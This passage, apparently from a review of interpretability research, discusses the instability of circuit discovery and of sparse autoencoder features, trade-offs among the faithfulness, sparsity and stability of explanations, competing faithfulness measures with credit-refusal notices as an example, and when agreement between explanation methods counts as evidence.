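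The search results are still far from random. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for GPT-2 on the year task, the 330 resulting circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 connections, so nearly 99% of the connections appeared in none of them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which covers one model and one task, reports an instability of 0.27 for circuits found with different defensible settings, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

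Researchers can report this variation instead of choosing one circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search under many settings and sorts connections into core, contingent and noise by how often they appear. This seems more honest than presenting a single diagram, although what counts as core depends on which settings the researcher includes.

### Different circuits for different templates

Paraphrasing can also change the circuit found because the model really processes the two wordings differently. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) first tries to reduce the noise in the search, then separates this effect from it.

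A standard gradient method, EAP-IG, turns one prompt into another in small steps. It averages the output's sensitivity to a connection's signal over the steps, then multiplies that average by the signal's total change. Suppose the signal changes by 9 in the first of two steps, but the output does not respond to it. In the second step, the signal changes by 1 and the output changes by the same amount. The connection has contributed 1, but EAP-IG gives it 0.5 × 10 = 5. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies sensitivity by change within each step and adds the results, which gives 9 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.

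One test compared the circuits that CEAP and EAP-IG each found from four samples of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a set of about 10,000, for four models and three tasks. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, while being about as faithful. Some of the instability under resampling therefore comes from the scoring formula, and a better formula can remove that part.

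Circuits still differed between templates, which are sentence patterns into which researchers insert different words, such as "The teacher next to the parents" or "The teacher that the parents like" for the verb task. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them.

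A search can find nearly the same circuit every time even if the model never uses that combination of connections on any prompt. Suppose half the prompts follow template A, which uses connections 1 to 100, and half follow template B, which uses connections 101 to 200. A search that averages over all the prompts and keeps the top 100 connections will keep roughly the strongest 50 from each template. New samples with the same mixture will give nearly the same circuit, so it is very stable. But its Jaccard index with either template's real circuit is only about 0.33 (50 shared connections out of 150 in total).

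A circuit from one template can also fail on another. Wu and colleagues took the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and applied it to "The teachers the parent". For the second prompt, the full model gave the right verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the wrong one. With the circuit from the first prompt, the wrong form was 0.22 higher. They interpret this as the circuit working in reverse. But the circuit may have done nothing, because in their test the rest of the model responds to a prompt that calls for the other verb form.

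They hoped that Gao and colleagues' sparse models, which have few connections, would use one circuit for all templates, but the models did not. On the quotation-mark task, the average index between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with similar predictive ability. Increasing the sparsity raised the overlap between templates, but it also raised the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the increase may only mean that each component was used for more tasks.

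Wu and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible because a task can have endless templates. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.31 share 47% of their connections, far more than expected by chance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also cites evidence that, in a larger GPT-2 model, the circuit for the Mary and John task shares about 78% of its most important heads with the circuit for an unrelated task about coloured objects. Models may reuse the same heads but connect them differently. If so, describing a circuit by its heads would carry over to new wordings better than listing its connections.

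### Circuits with a guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee against changes to the examples. Their method works with any search:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that are left.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times with fresh deletions.
4. Keep a component only if the share of runs that selected it is clearly above a threshold t, such as 95%.

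The guarantee relies on the fact that an example cannot influence a run that deletes it. With p = 0.6, replacing one example makes no difference to 60% of the runs. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, from above 95% to above 55%, which is still a majority. With r changed examples, a share p^r of the runs is unaffected, so the majority survives as long as

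r ≤ log(1.5 − t) / log p

For t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this allows one change. For t = 0.90 and p = 0.99, it allows 50 changes, but each run keeps an average of only one prompt in 100.

The proof by Anani and colleagues covers only the majority vote, although they state that the circuit itself stays the same after such changes. A component whose share falls from 96% to 56% still has a majority, but it would drop out of the new circuit because it no longer passes the 95% threshold. The guarantee also assumes that the search method and its settings stay fixed. If two components are interchangeable, so that each appears in half the runs, the method leaves out both, as stability selection does with near-duplicate features.

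Certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. The table shows each method's best accuracy and the share of the network it needed to reach it, for an image classifier (ResNet-101) and GPT-2 small:

| Test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 78% | 83% (70% of network) | 95% (34%) |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
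| Mary and John | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| Later year | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

The rows for photographs are easy to misread because the researchers tested each class's circuit only on pictures of that class. A circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Where the full model is right 7% of the time and the circuit 94%, the two must disagree on at least 87% of the pictures, so the circuit is a poor account of what the model does. The GPT-2 results are more convincing because the smaller circuits matched the full model.

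### When several explanations fit equally well

More data and better searches reduce sampling noise, but they can't narrow the result to one circuit if several explain the behaviour perfectly. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of evidence can single out one value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in networks small enough to check exhaustively.

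One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tried every subnetwork and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. On average, each could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

One circuit can have many readings because someone has to decide which activity counts as "on". Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each of which is either 0 or 1. The neuron computes "A or B" if an activity of 1 or more counts as on, but "A and B" if only 2 counts.

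Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on networks with between two and five neurons per hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the layers grew, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit still didn't narrow the explanations to one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits.

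These counts probably exaggerate the number of distinct mechanisms, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives a second perfect circuit. The researchers also judged circuits only by their answers. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which damages the circuit and the model in the same way, would presumably rule out some of these circuits. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations for each function.

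Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activity to change its behaviour. Circuits from two samples of examples had a Jaccard index of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and they reduced the unwanted behaviour by similar amounts, so either circuit will do for steering. Someone who wants to know which algorithm the model runs has to find an input for which the candidate algorithms would give different outputs, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted that a long list would make their model close a bracket wrongly.

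### Features that depend on the random seed

Circuits built from a sparse autoencoder's features have a further source of instability, because retraining the autoencoder can change the features themselves. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if the directions that detect the feature and the directions that write it back both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of up to 46 degrees.

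Autoencoders for a small model, Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Those for Llama 3 8B had four times as many features and shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found a less worrying pattern. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

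| Method | Features active at once | Variation reproduced | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Fixed number of active features | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Fixed number of active features | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The older penalty gives by far the most stable features but reproduces the model's activity least accurately. Learned thresholds lose little accuracy and remove about two thirds of the unstable features. Among autoencoders with a fixed number of active features, the sparser one was more stable, although the theorem about the lasso might suggest the opposite. That theorem concerns a choice between duplicate inputs, whereas here allowing more active features seems to leave training less constrained in which features it produces.

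Unstable features also matter less to the model's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for those features being active less often. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of the model's activity in every run. That region is therefore a stable finding, even though each autoencoder divided it into different features.

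To get a more stable autoencoder, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting autoencoder reproduced the model's activity almost as well as an ordinary one. This method avoids the trade-off but requires training several autoencoders first. Training for longer did not avoid it, because the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

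### Whether the labels survive

A feature's human-readable label can be accurate even if no other autoencoder finds that feature. Labels can also fail on new text. Paulo and Belrose tested labels by having a language model use each one to tell 100 passages in which the feature was active from 100 in which it was not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, and a quarter of labels scored below 0.62. So a typical label is informative but often wrong about particular passages.

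A feature whose label scores highly may not reappear in the other autoencoder. One label, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865, but the feature's closest match in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. A feature for percentage signs did appear in both autoencoders, and its two labels scored 0.95 and 0.97.

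The wording of a feature's label gives some indication of whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 39% of the labels for unstable features mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could distinguish unstable features from stable ones with 88% accuracy using only the labels.

They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. Many features still got labels with high scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply. The high scores resemble Adebayo and colleagues' finding that some saliency maps look sensible on a random network. Retraining the autoencoder with another seed reveals a problem that checking its labels against more text would miss.

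Labels for circuits can fail in a similar way. In Anani and colleagues' image classifier, the ordinary circuit for digital watches included neurons that responded to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. The label "watch circuit" would work for those photographs but could mislead someone trying to understand how the classifier handles a picture of a watch on a table.

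## Choosing a balance of properties for a given task

When an explanation cannot have every property, the best compromise depends on what its reader will do with it.

### Which properties help with which task

In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) tested this with three artificial models that make some of the properties conflict. One has ten features whose weights change as the first feature passes certain values. Another adds fast waves to a steady trend. The last bases each decision on one of two features, depending on the value of a third.

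Participants received four kinds of attribution. One was as faithful as possible with no other restrictions, one named only two features (sparse), one was the same for every input (stable), and one was both sparse and stable. The last three were roughly as faithful as their restrictions allowed.

To avoid testing every combination on people, Nofshin and colleagues first ran the study on simulated users. These were small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. One version imitated people under time pressure by adding up only the two largest scores in an attribution.

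The researchers then recruited 287 people, of whom 156 passed a comprehension check. The tasks were about the health of imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each person saw one kind of explanation, studied ten solved examples and answered 30 questions. Each group had about ten people.

| Task | Best for simulated users | All participants | Better-scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|
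| Auditing: did the decision use a forbidden feature? | Faithful | Faithful beat all the others | Faithful beat all the others |
| What-if: will the output rise or fall if one feature changes? | Stable | Stable clearly beat only sparse | Stable beat all the others |
| Predicting the output | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-and-stable | Faithful beat both stable kinds |
| Predicting the output under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

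The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations. Seven held for all participants and 13 for the better-scoring half, and none was significantly reversed. The second result is weaker evidence because selecting people by their scores left only about five in each group. The researchers deliberately included questions on which the simulated users had succeeded only with the explanation predicted to be best, so the differences may be smaller on ordinary questions.

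The auditing result is the clearest. The forbidden feature often had a small weight, so an explanation limited to two features would leave it out. One participant with a sparse explanation noticed that the feature's score was zero even in solved examples where the decision had depended on it.

The what-if result is harder to interpret because the stable explanation was also the model's true long-run trend. Like the averaged slope of the wavy function, it was more faithful for large changes than the exact slope. One feature's contribution to that model is 20x + 5 sin(20x). At x = 0.157, extrapolating from the exact slope gives a fall of 40 in the output when x increases by 0.5, but the output actually rises by 12.7. An equally stable explanation with the wrong trend would presumably not have helped.

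Participants given the stable explanation often ignored it and worked out rules from the solved examples instead, with good results. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an explanation that never changes is easier to ignore.

The time-pressure result shows that the better-scoring participants did worse with an unnecessarily long explanation, not that people prefer a short explanation to a faithful one. A sparse explanation of that model is already perfectly faithful, so the researchers had to pad the "faithful" one with extra weights that cancelled out. The two explanations disagreed with the model on 4% and 7% of inputs respectively.

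### Setting the balance with weights

Once someone knows which properties matter for a task, they can build an explanation to match. Tadesse and colleagues write a loss for each property, which is lower when the explanation has more of it, and choose the explanation E that minimises a weighted sum:

λ₁ × loss₁(E) + λ₂ × loss₂(E) + …

Consider two neighbouring inputs on the wavy function x + 0.1 sin(50x), one where the slope is 6 and one where it is −4. Let e₁ and e₂ be the scores that the explanation gives x at these inputs. If stability has weight λ and faithfulness has the rest, the best scores minimise

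(1 − λ) × [(e₁ − 6)² + (e₂ + 4)²] + λ × (e₁ − e₂)²

| Weight on stability, λ | Scores e₁ and e₂ | Faithfulness loss | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 and −4.00 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 4.33 and −2.33 | 5.6 | 44.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.67 and −0.67 | 22.2 | 11.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 and 0.74 | 44.9 | 0.3 |

As λ approaches 1, both scores approach the average slope, 1. Once λ exceeds two thirds, the second score is positive, so the explanation is wrong about the direction of small changes there.

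With positive weights, no other explanation can be better on one of these losses without being worse on the other. SmoothGrad does not guarantee this. Tadesse and colleagues found that adding more noise made its explanations of a cubic function less faithful without making them more stable by their measure. The gradient of x³ is 3x², and averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ², so every explanation shifts by the same amount and the differences between them stay the same. For the exponential function, smoothing multiplies every gradient by the same factor, which makes the explanations both less faithful and less stable.

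The weights are easy to adjust but harder to interpret. In the table, equal weights remove 89% of the instability but cause 44% of the greatest possible loss of faithfulness. The effect of the weights can also depend on the units of the output. Suppose faithfulness and sparsity have equal weights, and sparsity is measured by the sum of absolute scores. The best explanation then moves each slope 0.5 closer to zero and drops any feature whose slope is smaller than that, such as one with a slope of 0.4. If the same output is expressed in units ten times smaller, that slope becomes 4 and the feature stays, with a score of 3.5.

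The stability loss also links the inputs, so one applicant's explanation can depend on who else is on the list. When the inputs are not known in advance, Tadesse and colleagues treat the gradients as noisy measurements of a smoothly varying explanation and estimate that explanation with Gaussian process regression, a standard curve-fitting method. They did not test any of these explanations on people.

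As the linear model with a thousand non-zero weights showed, an explanation cannot always be best on all four properties. Taken literally, the losses for these properties are even stricter, because the sparsity loss is lowest when every score is zero, and such an explanation is perfectly faithful only if the model's output never changes.

### Faithful for what purpose

A weight on faithfulness means little until someone chooses a measure of it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that eight common measures differ in three choices:

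- *Comparisons:* the altered inputs on which to run the model.
- *Assessment:* the response that counts in the explanation's favour.
- *Aggregation:* the way to combine the results into one number.

In their example, a model with four features gives an input a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Each of three attributions then names the two features to which it gives the highest scores:

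| Attribution | Features named | Error in predicting single removals (lower is better) | Model's score with only the named features (higher is better) | Model's score without them (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 1 |

Each attribution is the most faithful by one measure. The top row is best for finding the single entry whose correction would matter most, and the middle row for finding the pair of features that best supports the score by itself. The bottom row is best for finding the pair whose removal would lower the score most. Features 3 and 4 matter little separately, but removing both lowers the score by 19.

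Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement whose details are left open, and that anyone who uses a measure should justify those details for the case at hand. This seems right for the measures they examine, all of which run the model on altered inputs. They leave out measures that alter the model itself, such as by retraining it without certain features.

### Reasons for refusing credit

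Shanklin and colleagues apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. A notice gives the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and the official interpretation of the rules requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation does not require lenders to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and it prescribes no method for choosing the reasons. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

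In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing the reasons. It compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in risk score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking notices by the following measure of faithfulness:

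1. Replace a random group of the applicant's factors with the reference values and run the model again. Very small and very large groups come up most often.
2. Record how far the risk score falls, along with the share of the notice's reasons that were in the group.
3. Calculate the correlation between these two numbers over all the comparisons.

A notice performs well if the risk falls most when the replaced group contains many of the reasons listed in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues examine only whether the comparisons are justified, and leave assessment and aggregation to future work.

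They favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because a notice should explain why the applicant was refused rather than approved and show where the application fell short. Nair and colleagues' method allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature. The choice of reference can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose an applicant's income adds 3 points of risk and their credit history adds 2, compared with someone who barely qualifies. Compared with the stronger profile, income adds 4 and credit history adds 6. The main reason changes from income to credit history, although the model and the applicant are the same.

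The rules only partly support this choice. One of the two official example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other compares them with all applicants.

Using Shapley values is harder to justify. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, independently. The Shapley method gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But fixing either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than fixing either of the listed factors. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check that record.

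Ranking each factor by the effect of fixing it alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so both score zero. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement. Listing the pair as one joint reason would solve the problem in both examples, but the notice would be longer and the lender would have to search for such pairs.

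### Reporting several explanations

When several explanations are about equally good, another option is to report more than one. Li (2026) argues for this in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, on the grounds that any simplified explanation is wrong about some cases and can fail badly if those cases become more common.

Li illustrates the problem with 10,000 simulated credit scores calculated from a simple formula. Five kinds of model learned to predict the scores accurately. SHAP ranked credit enquiries first and length of credit history second for every model. It then ranked credit use above late payments for three models and below them for the other two. The two factors are almost equally important in the formula, at 25 and 24. A short summary can cover all five rankings here, with enquiries first, history second, and the other two about level.

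For more complicated data, Li has a language model write rules in plain English, predict outcomes from them, and revise them after seeing its errors. About 50 runs start from different prompts, with some features hidden at random. The system then splits the explanations into separate claims and keeps each claim that appears in more than half of the explanations. On data from a Chinese live-streaming platform, accuracy in predicting clicks rose from 75.5% with one explanation to 76.5% with 10 and 77.1% with 50, but did not improve further with 100.

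The reader gets one summary, which is much easier to read than 50 sets of rules but loses some of the advantages of seeing them all. Like stability selection, a majority vote can drop both of two interchangeable features. The summary can also be longer than any of the explanations it summarises. If one explanation names income and debt, another names income and age, and a third names debt and age, each feature has a two-thirds majority, so the summary names all three.

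Li uses "faithfulness" to mean being true to the patterns in the data, not to a particular model. Like averaging over retrained models, this kind of faithfulness suits a researcher better than a refused applicant. Li's system is a partial exception, because it makes its predictions by reading the rules. When Li replaced the rules with irrelevant text of the same length in training, accuracy was only 71.1%, so the content of the rules affects the predictions. Li leaves it to future work to test whether people find the summaries useful.

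### When agreement between methods is evidence

Different methods may produce the same explanation even when that explanation is not faithful. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness. They argue that robust explanations should generally be faithful, and that faithful explanations from different methods should have some findings in common. The second claim, even if true, does not imply that an explanation is faithful whenever different methods agree on it.

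Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two methods each predict whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same errors, they always agree, and they are right 80% of the time.

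Many explanation methods are closely related, so they are likely to share errors. The gradient and Integrated Gradients both gave blank maps for Fokkema and colleagues' picture with no contrast. The maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. In both cases, the methods agreed because they use similar calculations.

Methods can also disagree without any of them being wrong. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the three attributions differ, but each is the best answer to a different question. Agreement is most informative when the methods address the same question in different ways, for example when an attribution matches the result of changing the feature.

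An example from Lee and colleagues shows that even a perfectly reproducible finding can have two interpretations. A model translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. One neuron controls this choice, but in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might therefore respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to the mention of a man, which would not. Both interpretations fit every training sentence, so applying more methods to those sentences cannot show which is correct. Researchers can distinguish them by testing a sentence that describes the doctor as a woman. The neuron should be active if it responds to the profession and inactive if it responds to men.
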